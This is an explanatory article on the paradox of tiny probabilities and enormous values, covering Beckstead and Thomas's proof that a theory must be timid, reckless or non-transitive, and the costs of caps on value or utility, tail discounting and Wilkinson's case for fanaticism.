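# Timidity and the Paradox of Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values

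## The paradox: why a theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive

A theory for ranking risky options is timid if, in some cases, no improvement in a good outcome, however large, makes up for a very slight drop in its probability. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that any theory that avoids timidity has one of two other awkward properties, recklessness or non-transitivity. A reckless theory ranks a minute chance of a big enough good above any sure good. A non-transitive theory breaks the rule that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

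### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, introduce the problem with a deathbed story. There is no afterlife, but God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life on Earth. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After an hour and 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

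| Swaps made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | about 0.001 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each ticket is a *prospect*, an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The years on the ticket are its *payoff*, an amount of some good above a fixed baseline (here, dying tonight). To calculate a prospect's *expected value*, multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add the results. If every happy year counts the same, each swap multiplies the ticket's expected value by 9.99, so anyone who ranks tickets by expected value takes all 50,000 swaps.

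Most people would want to stop at some point, which means refusing one particular swap. Someone who stops after 300 swaps has a 74 percent chance of 10³⁰⁰ years, and has refused a chance at ten times as many years because that chance is less than a tenth of a percentage point lower. It is hard to see why swap 301 would be a bad deal if swap 300 was a good one.

The paradox can arise for any good if more of it is better than less and a lot more is a lot better. In a *Summary* of the paper, Tomi Francis uses lives saved instead of extra years of life, since extra years might eventually stop being worth anything if even a happy person would get bored. Each ticket, if it wins, saves ten times as many lives as the one before, so each further ticket raises the expected number of lives saved almost tenfold.

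### The definitions and the proof

A theory is reckless if, for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, however small, there is some finite payoff y large enough that a probability p of getting y is better than getting x for certain. The size of y can depend on both x and p. A reckless person therefore doesn't have to think that one fixed prize is worth gambling on however small its probability, and may well demand a bigger prize if the odds get worse.

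The order is different for timidity. However strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there are a finite payoff x, a positive probability p and a slightly smaller positive probability q such that no finite payoff y at probability q is better than x at probability p. Here x, p and q are chosen first, and the same three must work for every y. One such case for each definition of "slight" is enough. A timid person can therefore accept thousands of the devil's swaps and still be timid for refusing one, however large the finite payoff offered.

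The 2020 working paper by Beckstead and Thomas, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, measured a slight reduction in probability as a percentage. For any s, there is a payoff and a probability at which nothing compensates for cutting that probability by s percent. The published paper allows any rule about which positive probabilities are close to each other, provided that if p is close to q, then q is close to p, and that every probability is close to all those in some small interval around it.

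Both versions require only that no y be better, so a timid theory can rank the two prospects as equal or not rank them at all. In the 2020 abstract, timid theories "recommend" passing up great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. In the abstracts of the second version (Global Priorities Institute, 2021) and the published one, they "permit" it, which is better because it allows for these cases.

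Suppose a theory is not timid. Then for at least one definition of "slight", a big enough payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. Say a slight drop is a cut of 0.1 percent or less, and start with 100 years of happy life for sure. Some payoff y₁ is large enough that y₁ at probability 0.999 is better than the sure 100 years. Some y₂ is large enough that y₂ at 0.999² is better than y₁ at 0.999, and so on, with the payoffs growing by whatever factor each step requires. After 27,618 steps, with the last one trimmed to fit, the probability is exactly one in a trillion. By transitivity, a one-in-a-trillion chance of the final payoff is better than 100 years for sure. A stricter definition of "slight" makes the chain longer but still finite. Cuts of one part in a million, for example, need about 27.6 million steps. Since the same construction works from any starting payoff down to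 any positive probability, the theory is reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas's condition on closeness ensures that the chain cannot get stuck on the way down, with ever smaller steps that approach some threshold probability, say one half, but never get past it. The threshold has its own small interval of close neighbours. Once the chhas entered that interval, one slight drop takes it to the threshold and another takes it below. (In mathematical terms, the interval from p to 1 is compact, so finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it.) Someone can still insist that no payoff at a probability just below one half is ever better than a particular payoff at a probability just above it. But that view is timid, because it implies that there is a slight drop in probability that no increase in payoff can make up for.

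The trilemma also has a negative version, with years of suffering in place of years of happy life. A negatively timid person refuses a slightly higher probability of suffering even when there would be far less of it. A negatively reckless person prefers many years of certain suffering to a tiny chance of sufficiently many more years. Beckstead and Thomas find negative timidity, if anything, harder to accept than positive timidity.

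Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, uses the same chain to argue for what he calls fanaticism, which is nearly the same claim as recklessness. He starts with one stranger's life saved for certain, moves to 10¹⁰ lives at probability 0.999999, and continues until success is as improbable as anyone likes. Each step relies on Minimal Trade-Offs, the principle that there is some fixed ratio r below 1 such that, for any value v at any probability p, some large enough multiple of v at probability r × p is better. Together with transitivity, this implies fanaticism, the claim that for any finite value and any positive probability, some finite value at that probability is better than the first value for sure. Wilkinson does not think the chain settles much by itself. He grants that some readers will find it easier to reject Minimal Trade-Offs than to accept fanaticism, and that rejecting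 it has no obvious drawback beyond the clash with intuition. His other arguments are meant to show that it has further drawbacks.

### Where the argument came from

The devil's offer first appeared in Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, which devoted chapter 6 to the paradox. The numbers were slightly different. Each trade multiplied the probability by 0.9999, and there were 10,000 trades. Beckstead mistakenly put the final chance at about one in 20,000, which would take about 99,000 trades to reach. The correct figure is about 0.37, and swapping a near-certain year of life for a 37 percent chance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ years is not obviously reckless. The argument does not depend on these numbers, and the later papers use ones that work. Beckstead offered no solution, and proposed that people go on using their inconsistent principles, but "tastefully".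 Thomas joined for the 2020 working paper and contributed most of the new ideas. *Noûs* published the final version online in 2023 and in print in June 2024 (Beckstead and Thomas 2024).

A similar argument had been on the internet since at least 2009. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a salesman's customer starts with an 80 percent chance of living for 10 to the power of 10 billion years. For a penny, the salesman replaces that number of years with 10 to the power of that number, and reduces the probability of survival by one millionth of its value. Further upgrades are free. After about two billion upgrades, the customer has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of an unimaginably long life, and will otherwise die within the hour. Yudkowsky credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who had used it against utility functions with no upper limit, and says he finds the dilemma confusing.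 Beckstead and Thomas went further by proving the trilemma in general form and examining the consequences of each option.

### What recklessness costs

Refusing any one of the devil's swaps seems odd, but whoever takes them all almost certainly dies at once. Beckstead and Thomas allow that balking at this might be a mistake, and they raise two further objections, one about gambles with no largest prize and the other about infinite payoffs.

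The St Petersburg gamble, the classic gamble with no largest prize, offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of some good, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and in general a 1/2ⁿ chance of 2ⁿ. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many prizes, so the expected value is infinite. Yet according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play for money. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the prizes instead of the prizes themselves. This is an early use of a utility function, the rule a theory uses to assign numbers to outcomes before averaging them by probability. With logarithms, the St Petersburg gamble has a finite expected utility, but if the nth prize is raised to 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, the expected utility is infinite again. A similar gamble can be built for any utility function without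 an upper limit, a point that Beckstead and Thomas trace to Karl Menger in 1934.

An infinite expected value makes the St Petersburg gamble better than any prize it can give. Francis shows this by comparing a sure 50 years of life with a St Petersburg gamble that ends after the 51st prize. The shortened gamble has an expected value of 51 years, so it is better than the sure 50, and the full gamble is better still. The same argument works for any other finite number of years. Now suppose there are two independent St Petersburg gambles, A and B. Whatever prize B gives, its owner would gladly swap it for A, unplayed. But A cannot be better than B, since the two have the same prizes at the same odds. This violates what Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that if a prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than that other prospect.

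The argument so far assumes that people should maximize expected value or utility. Beckstead and Thomas drop that assumption and build a generalized St Petersburg gamble from recklessness alone. For any payoff x₀, recklessness implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure. There is also an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, an x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for sure, and so on without end. (For someone who maximizes expected value, the payoffs might be 1, 3, 13, 105, 1,681 and so on.) The generalized gamble offers a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ, for every n.

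This gamble can be compared with any of its prizes, such as x₂. Because the gamble includes a 1/8 chance of x₃, it always yields at least as much as a simpler gamble that gives a 1/8 chance of x₃ and nothing otherwise. It is therefore at least as good as the simpler gamble, which by construction is better than getting x₂ for certain. So the original gamble is also better than x₂, and the same reasoning applies to every other prize. Besides recklessness, the argument assumes only transitivity and outcome-outcome dominance, the principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens. A reckless theory that keeps transitivity must therefore violate one of the two dominance principles. Theories that are timid because they cap value or discount tiny probabilities avoid this problem.

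Paul Christiano reached a related result without assuming transitivity in the post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. Suppose each outcome in an endless series is so good that a 50% chance of it, with a 50% chance of the first and worst outcome, is better than getting the previous outcome for certain. A gamble gives these outcomes, in order, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If each outcome is replaced by the 50% gamble that beats it, every part of the original gamble improves. But the total probability of each outcome stays the same, so the new gamble is identical to the old one, which makes it better than itself. The questionable step is the assumption that improving each of infinitely many parts must improve the whole, and several commenters on the post challenged it.

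The other objection to recklessness is that it leads to infinity obsession, which Beckstead and Thomas define as ranking any positive probability of an infinite payoff, however small, above any finite payoff for sure. For any finite payoff x and positive probability p, recklessness implies that some finite payoff y at probability p is better than x for sure. An infinite payoff is better than y, so an infinite payoff at probability p is at least as good as y at probability p. By transitivity, it is also better than x for sure.

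Reckless people at least respond to odds, unlike the infinity-obsessed. Beckstead illustrates the difference with a shop, run by God, where everything costs $20 and the customer has only $20. One item adds a million years of life and fails 1 percent of the time. Another works half the time and adds a number of years that starts with 1,000,000, but the rest of its zeros have faded. A third offers a chance of living forever, with odds of one in a number that starts with 1,000,000,000 and whose remaining zeros are also illegible. A timid customer, for whom a million years is close to as good as a life can get, buys the first item without asking about the others. A reckless customer asks how many zeros have faded from the second. An infinity-obsessed customer buys the chance of living forever, however small it is.

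It is less clear how much this would change in practice. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping civilization survive and flourish might also be the best way to reach any infinite payoff. But the reasons for acting would become very strange. The main reason not to smoke would be the hope of living until someone finds a way to provide infinite value, not the risk of lung cancer. And in a far future where people are nearly sure that infinite payoffs are impossible, an infinity-obsessed society would probably keep spending almost everything on the search for one instead of building a utopia.

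Better arithmetic for infinities helps only a little. *Evaluating the Infinite* (September 2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones of different sizes. A St Petersburg gamble then has a definite infinite value, and a one-half chance of playing it is worth half as much, as one would hope. But any positive real-number probability of a large enough infinite prize still beats that gamble and every other gamble on finite prizes.

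### Can anyone trust intuitions about tiny probabilities?

Defenders of recklessness can reply that people are bad at thinking about small chances, and Wilkinson cites several experiments that support this. In one, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people treat a 1 percent chance as zero, their aversion to a one-in-a-trillion gamble is weak evidence that the gamble is bad.

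This seems right, but it favours recklessness less than one might think. The case against timidity also rests on an intuition, that 10³⁰¹ years is so much better than 10³⁰⁰ that it justifies a little extra risk, and nobody has a reliable feel for numbers of that size. Beckstead and Thomas note that payoffs that grow without limit are hard to grasp. They add that in real life a promise of astronomical gains at tiny odds is a good reason to suspect a trick, and that this suspicion may affect judgments even about cases where a trick is ruled out. The dominance argument is harder to dismiss in this way, because its principles look compelling whatever the size of the probabilities.

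### Giving up transitivity, or giving up the theory

Someone who rejects transitivity can say that every swap is an improvement and that the last ticket is still no better than the first. But if the last ticket is worse than the first, they can lose money by trading. Yudkowsky's customer pays a second penny to get back his original 80 percent chance, and ends up where he started, two cents poorer. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the option of rejecting transitivity unexamined and refer readers to Larry Temkin, who supervised Beckstead's thesis and has written at length on the subject. They are not inclined to reject transitivity, though they think it fair to become more confident that it fails.

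In the 2024 blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel adds a fourth option to the three, which is to reject formal approaches to decision in such cases. Physicists do not apply quantum mechanics and general relativity to every problem, even though both theories look perfectly general, and Schwitzgebel thinks decision theory has a similarly limited range. In his view, it stops working below some vague threshold of probability, and a rational person can then ignore its results. He declines on principle to say where that threshold is.

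Richard Chappell, another philosopher, objected in the comments that anyone with settled dispositions about all of the devil's offers will be timid, reckless or non-transitive, whether or not those dispositions follow a formula. Schwitzgebel answered that it is reasonable not to commit oneself in advance. He added that there might be a most reasonable thing to do if the devil appeared, but nobody can know now what it would be, and a life of 10⁵⁰⁰ years may be too strange for anyone to evaluate.

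That is a sensible attitude for a person to take, but it does not get around the proof. Timidity requires only that, at some point in the chain, no larger payoff at the slightly lower probability be better. A ranking that does not rank the two options at that point, however large the next payoff is, meets this condition and so counts as timid.

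## Three ways to limit the value of long shots, and the verdicts each gives

### A cap on value

The most natural reason to refuse one of the devil's swaps is that the ticket you already have is about as good as a ticket can be. If 10³⁰⁰ happy years are worth nearly as much as any number of happy years can be, ten times as many are hardly any better and don't justify even a tiny extra risk.

Beckstead and Thomas explain that a theory ranking prospects by expected value is timid if and only if it caps value. If value has no cap, then for any payoff x, and any cut in its probability from p to q, some payoff y is worth more than p/q times as much as x. A chance q of y then has a higher expected value than a chance p of x, so a big enough payoff always makes up for the cut, and the theory is not timid. (If p is 1 and q is minute, the same argument shows that the theory is reckless.) If value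 has a cap, some payoff reaches 99.9999 percent of it, and no finite payoff can make up for a 0.0001 percent cut in the probability of getting that payoff. If a "slight" drop has to be smaller than that, the same argument works with a starting payoff closer to the cap.

For example, let x happy years have the value x/(x + 100). This value rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and the first hundred years bring it to 1/2. The devil's first few tickets then score as follows.

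| Swaps made | Years | Value | Probability | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0909 | 0.9990 | 0.0908 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5000 | 0.9980 | 0.4990 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9091 | 0.9970 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9901 | 0.9960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.999001 | 0.995010 | 0.994016 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.999900 | 0.994015 | 0.993916 |

Someone with these values takes five swaps and refuses the sixth, however many years the devil offers. Value is capped at 1 and the sixth ticket's probability of success is 0.999⁶, so its expected value is at most 0.994015, which is less than the fifth ticket's 0.994016.

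Let u(x) be the number the theory gives to payoff x. In general, a person who holds x at probability p will refuse every larger payoff at a lower probability q if u(x) divided by the cap is at least q/p. With the function above, no larger payoff will make up for a 0.1 percent cut in probability once x is at least 99,900 years, or for a cut of one part in a million once x is at least about 100 million years.

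A cap on value is more plausible for some goods than for others. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams's classic argument that extra years of a single life have limited value, though they doubt it. It is harder to see why the ten-billionth life saved should matter less than the first. On the usual reading of utilitarianism, helping n people by a given amount is n times as good as helping one, so value has no cap. Giving priority to the badly off or counting equality as a separate good doesn't automatically produce a cap either.

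### A cap on utility

Someone who thinks each additional life saved adds the same value can still refuse the devil's offer because they are averse to risk. A risk-averse person would rather save 10 lives for sure than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11. Expected utility theory represents this with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the payoff grows.

Timidity requires utility to level off under a cap, as x/(x + 100) does. Ordinary risk aversion is not enough. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm, for example, has no upper limit, so anyone who uses it will still accept a tiny chance of a big enough prize. The arithmetic in the table stays the same if its third column lists utilities instead of values, but the reason for refusing the sixth swap changes. A million years may now be ten times as good as 100,000, but the person won't run a 0.1 percent greater risk to get them.

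In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) notes that caps on utility follow from the standard axioms of expected utility theory, in particular from Continuity. Take three prospects, with A the best, B in the middle and C the worst. Continuity implies that a gamble between A and C is worse than B if the chance of getting A is small enough. Without a cap, A could be a St Petersburg gamble with infinite expected utility. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it would also have infinite expected utility, so no chance of A would be small enough. This argument works only if the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many prizes, but most people who find Continuity plausible don't make an exception for those.

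Critics of expected utility theory object that it uses a single function to represent both how good outcomes are and how much risk is acceptable. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory uses a utility function u for the value of outcomes and a separate function r for attitudes to risk. The risk function adjusts the probabilities, rising from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, so a chance p of getting y, and otherwise nothing, has value r(p)u(y).

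Buchak's theory is still reckless unless u has a cap, even for cautious people. If a cautious person has r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion. That is more than zero, so a prize with over a trillion times the utility of a sure payoff beats the sure payoff. With this kind of caution, a long shot needs a larger prize to be worth taking, but long shots are never ruled out. Since r already represents attitudes to risk, it is more natural to read a cap on u as a limit on how good outcomes can be. This prominent theory of risk therefore cannot explain timidity as risk aversion, and Beckstead and Thomas think this may count against timidity.

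### What the caps imply

Both kinds of cap also affect choices that don't involve tiny probabilities. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years bring a person extremely close to the cap, and two prospects depend on a fair coin flip. Prospect A gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Prospect B gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The additional years in B add so little value this close to the cap that the extra second of misery outweighs them, so A is better. In Kosonen's moral version, a vast number of additional happy lives on heads doesn't make up for one more person's headache on tails.

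Someone who caps value can reply that this only restates the view, since if 10⁸⁰ years are hardly better than 10¹⁰, a second of misery might well outweigh the difference. Someone who caps utility but not value can't give that reply. They admit that B's prize is enormously better than A's, just as likely, and comes with only one second of misery, yet they still choose A.

Caps can also favour long shots. In a case that Beckstead and Thomas call Lingering Doubt, everyone in Utopia lives extremely well, and the historical record indicates that past generations did too. Historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation falsified the record to hide a past as grim as our own. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the record is accurate. Another would give a similar benefit to a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the record is accurate,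 the world is already so close to the cap that the first policy adds almost no value. A cap can therefore rank the second policy higher, even though it almost certainly helps no one.

Suppose utility is x/(x + 100), where x is the number of units of good in the world. The world contains a million units if the record is accurate and 100 if it is not, and the conspiracy theory has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The first policy adds 10,000 units if the record is accurate, which raises expected utility by about one millionth. The second adds one unit if the conspiracy theory is true, which raises expected utility by about 2.5 millionths. The second policy therefore ranks higher, although its benefit is one ten-thousandth as large and about a thousandth as likely. The cap has made a remote possibility dominate the decision, which is what people usually adopt a cap to prevent.

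Kosonen finds a further problem for people who rank outcomes by total well-being but rank prospects by a capped utility of that total. They must sometimes prefer a prospect that is better for no one and worse for someone. Suppose Alice can have a well-being of 100 for sure, or toss a coin for 200 on heads and 60 on tails. If Alice were the only person, the function x/(x + 100) would give the toss an expected utility of 0.52 and the sure thing 0.50, so let us say the toss is better for her. Now suppose there are many other people and that, whatever Alice chooses, their lives are very good if the coin lands heads, with a total well-being of 10,000, and neutral if it lands tails. Alice's extra 100 on heads now adds less than 0.0001 to the utility, because the other people's well-being has already brought it near the cap. Her loss of 40 on tails still subtracts 0.125. The theory therefore ranks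 the sure thing higher, although the toss is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

The numbers in this example are only illustrative, but Kosonen proves that if utility has both an upper and a lower limit, a case like it exists whatever the individuals' own attitudes to risk. This should bother utilitarians most, because John Harsanyi's theorem, often considered one of the best arguments for their view, relies on the principle that a prospect is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

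### Ignoring small probabilities

Discounting small probabilities seems a more direct remedy than a cap. In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The Comte de Buffon later proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the idea, sets his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks each person may choose their own.

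The simple version, which ignores any outcome less probable than the threshold, fails because almost any outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. An even chance of ten happy years can be described as a single outcome with probability one half, or as a huge number of slightly different decades, each with a negligible probability. The offer is excellent under the first description but worthless under the second. Grouping equally good outcomes together doesn't help much. If a dart lands at random on a board where every point pays a different amount, each payment has probability zero, so the rule would ignore them all.

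The simple version can also favour a prospect that is never better and sometimes worse. Kosonen considers a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 3 percent. Prospect A pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing on the rest. Prospect B is the same except that it pays $100 instead of $10 on 50. The chance of winning $100 is 1 percent in A and 2 percent in B, both below the threshold, so the rule ignores those prizes and rescales the remaining probabilities. A is then worth about $5.05 and B $5.00, so the rule favours A.

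Beckstead and Thomas repair the view with tail discounting, which ignores the extremes of a prospect instead of its improbable outcomes. A payoff belongs to the right tail if the probability of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and to the left tail if the probability of doing at least that badly is below it. A payoff that straddles the edge of a tail counts partly as inside it. Tail discounting ranks prospects by the expected value of what lies between the tails, and uses the tails only to break ties. The dart is no longer a problem, because only the best and worst regions of the board are ignored. In Kosonen's example, A and B tie at about $5.11 without their tails, and the tie-breaker correctly favours B.

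Tail discounting also agrees with expected value about the coin toss between 10¹⁰ and 10⁸⁰ happy years, because a probability of one half is far above the threshold. But close to the threshold, it gives a stranger result than any cap does. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The chance of 10⁸⁰ lives lies entirely in the right tail, where it can only break ties, while a sliver of the chance of one life lies outside. Near the threshold, a bigger payoff cannot make up for a slightly lower probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call *threshold timidity*.

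Long shots with probabilities above the threshold are as attractive as ever. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no cap, any sure payoff is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some larger one, and that gamble is hardly more sensible than one with a probability of 0.00001. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts about as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or to cyclic preferences.

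Kosonen's main objection, which also appears in *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), is that discounters will pay for things they could have for free. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent. A discounter prefers a 50 percent chance of $1,000 to a sure $100. But they also prefer a 1.5 percent chance of $100 to a 0.75 percent chance of $1,000, because 0.75 percent is below the threshold. Each option in the second choice is a 1.5 percent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, so the preference should not have changed. This reversal violates the Independence axiom, which expected utility theory satisfies with or without a cap.

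To exploit this, someone gives the discounter a ticket with a 1.5 percent chance of $100 and explains that if it wins, the discounter may exchange the $100 for a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads. The discounter foresees accepting the exchange, so the ticket is in effect a 0.75 percent chance of $1,000, which they value at almost nothing. They therefore pay a cent for a ticket with the original prize and no later offer. They could have had the same chance at $100 for free by keeping the first ticket and declining the exchange.

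The obvious defence is to resolve in advance to decline, and stick to it. Kosonen answers with a version about harms. This ticket gives a trivial benefit 98 percent of the time. Otherwise it leads to a gamble with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe and a 51 percent chance of the same trivial benefit. The holder can give up this gamble and get nothing instead. At the start, the chance of catastrophe is 0.98 percent, so the discounter ignores it and plans to keep the gamble. If the gamble comes up, a resolute discounter has to accept a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, however terrible, for the sake of a trivial benefit. This is much worse than losing a cent, and the objection doesn't depend on whether exploitability is a sign of irrationality.

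Discounters also face the conflict between what is good for each person and what is good overall. Suppose a policy gives everyone in a large population a small benefit and a risk of severe harm just below the threshold. Discounters would judge the policy an improvement for each person, even though it is almost certain to harm someone severely.

### The raffle

Beckstead and Thomas also have an argument that applies to every timid theory, including any fourth kind without these defects. They use it to answer a natural defence of timidity, that a slight drop in the probability of an enormous payoff is a serious loss because the payoff is enormous.

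Suppose that a raffle has a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives, and that according to some timid theory this is no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives instead, except that 1 percent of the time the rescue mechanism malfunctions and saves only 999. This looks like a clear improvement, since it gives a 0.099 chance of saving ten times as many lives and a 0.001 chance of saving one fewer. The next version saves 100,000 lives when the mechanism works and 998 when it malfunctions. After 1,000 such steps, the raffle has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves none if the mechanism malfunctions. If every step is an improvement, then by transitivity the last raffle is better than the first, which contradicts the theory.

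A timid theorist who keeps transitivity must hold that at least one step is not an improvement. At that step, saving one fewer life in the unlikely malfunction must matter at least as much as saving ten times as many in an outcome 99 times as probable. With a utility of x/(x + 10) for x lives saved, for example, the first step to fail is the sixth, which raises the number saved from 100 million to a billion if the mechanism works and lowers it from 995 to 994 if it malfunctions. Replacing the billion with any larger finite number would not make the step worth taking. Under tail discounting, even the first step fails in a similar raffle whose probabilities lie on either side of the threshold.

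This makes timidity harder to accept than the devil's story does. Someone who refuses one of the devil's swaps at least keeps a good chance of something enormous, whereas refusing the sixth step protects one life in a one-in-a-thousand event.

### Timidity about harms

Capping the badness of harms is less plausible still. An additional year of agony does not seem to matter less because many others came before it. A lower limit on the utility of harms also makes people gamble, whereas a cap on the utility of goods makes them extremely cautious. Once things are bad enough, making them worse lowers utility very little, so even a small chance of escape is worth taking. If x years of suffering have a utility of −x/(x + 100), an even chance of 10⁸⁰ years of suffering or none is better than 101 years for certain.

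In Kosonen's example, a coin toss creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. With a lower limit on utility, it can be better to create vastly more unhappy lives on heads if a second person gets a lollipop on tails. Tail discounting has a similar implication, since it treats a vast harm with a probability just below the threshold as no worse than a small harm with a probability just above it. Beckstead and Thomas do not consider that view tenable.

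A theorist could put an upper limit on the utility of goods but no lower limit on the utility of harms. But the negative version of the trilemma implies that the theory would then be either reckless about harms or intransitive.

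## Wilkinson's case against timidity, and the replies

### Lives in distant galaxies

Besides the raffle, Beckstead and Thomas make one other argument against timid theories in general, which concerns places that a choice cannot affect. Suppose someone can create happy lives in our galaxy but cannot influence any other. Whatever the other galaxies contain, a tiny probability of creating some lives seems worse than a trillion times that probability of creating a trillion times as many. If lives count equally wherever they are, timid theories sometimes imply otherwise.

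To see why, compare three prospects, which yield these numbers of lives above a baseline.

| Prospect | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

C offers far more lives than B, but at probability p instead of p + q. According to a timid theory, C is in some cases not better than B, even though N is a trillion times n and q is at most a trillionth of p. Now suppose that the n lives that appear with probability p in every row would be in a distant galaxy, unaffected by anything done here. A is then what happens if nobody creates any lives here. According to the theory, C is still not better than B, even though B adds n lives with probability q and C adds a trillion times as many with at least a trillion times the probability.

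For example, suppose x lives have the value x/(x + 10¹⁰), with n = 10²³, N = 10³⁵ and q exactly one trillionth of p. If the distant lives exist, they already bring the world's value within 10⁻¹³ of the cap, so C adds at most about 10⁻¹³ × p to the expected value of A. B's lives appear only when the distant galaxy lacks those lives, so they add nearly the full value of 1. B therefore adds about 10⁻¹² × p, roughly ten times the most that C can add.

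### Dyson's Wager and the scale dilemma

Wilkinson's paper, published in *Ethics* in 2022, begins with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor can spend $2,000 on malaria bednets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson first proposed positronium computers, which could allow blissful minds to go on existing forever, but would work only if the universe had a structure that it probably lacks. The chance that the donation makes the difference might be one in 10¹⁰⁰, but infinitely many lives are at stake.

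Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should buy bednets, but argues that this intuition is wrong. His arguments concern large finite payoffs, but anyone who accepts them must also rank the research higher, since recklessness leads to infinity obsession.

Wilkinson assumes totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the total value of all the lives that ever exist in it, with each equally good life adding the same amount. This rules out a cap on value, though not a cap on utility. It also means that every outcome's total includes the lives of the ancient Egyptians, which matters later.

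His first new argument starts from the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose a theory is not fanatical, so for some probability ε and some sure payoff v, no payoff at probability ε is better than v. The next step is to consider sure payoffs smaller than v.

If a large payoff at probability ε is better than some smaller payoffs that are certain, the ranking can depend on the scale of the payoffs. With the capped utility x/(x + 100), for example, a 1-in-50 chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected utility of 0.0198, twice that of saving one life for sure. Multiplying both payoffs by 100 reverses the ranking, because a 1-in-50 chance of saving a million lives has an expected utility of 0.02, far below the 0.5 for saving 100 lives for sure.

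Or perhaps no payoff at probability ε, however large, is better than even a tiny sure payoff. Then there are two probabilities between ε and 1, as close together as one likes, such that no payoff at the lower one is better than even a trivial payoff at the higher one. Otherwise a series of small reductions in probability, each more than offset by a larger payoff, would lead from a sure payoff to a better one at probability ε. Tail discounting has this consequence at its threshold. Wilkinson adds that nobody knows probabilities precisely enough to tell which side of such a threshold they fall on.

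The dilemma is a stronger objection to thresholds than to caps. Wilkinson argues that totalism provides no natural unit of value, so a ranking should not depend on whether the values are 1 and 2 or 100 and 200. But saving one life and saving 100 are different outcomes, not the same outcome in different units, and a risk-averse person may treat them differently. Wilkinson grants that a version of totalism with a fixed unit would avoid the problem, but he thinks it would be less parsimonious and lack independent justification.

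### The Egyptology objection

In 1981, the philosopher Jeff McMahan pointed out that if we judge populations by their average well-being, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism have a similar problem, which is worst for those who cap utility. In the last example, saving 100 lives for sure was better than a 1-in-50 chance of saving a million. If ancient Egypt had already contributed the equivalent of 10,000 lives, the sure option would add only about 0.0001 to expected utility and the gamble about 0.0002, so the ranking would reverse.

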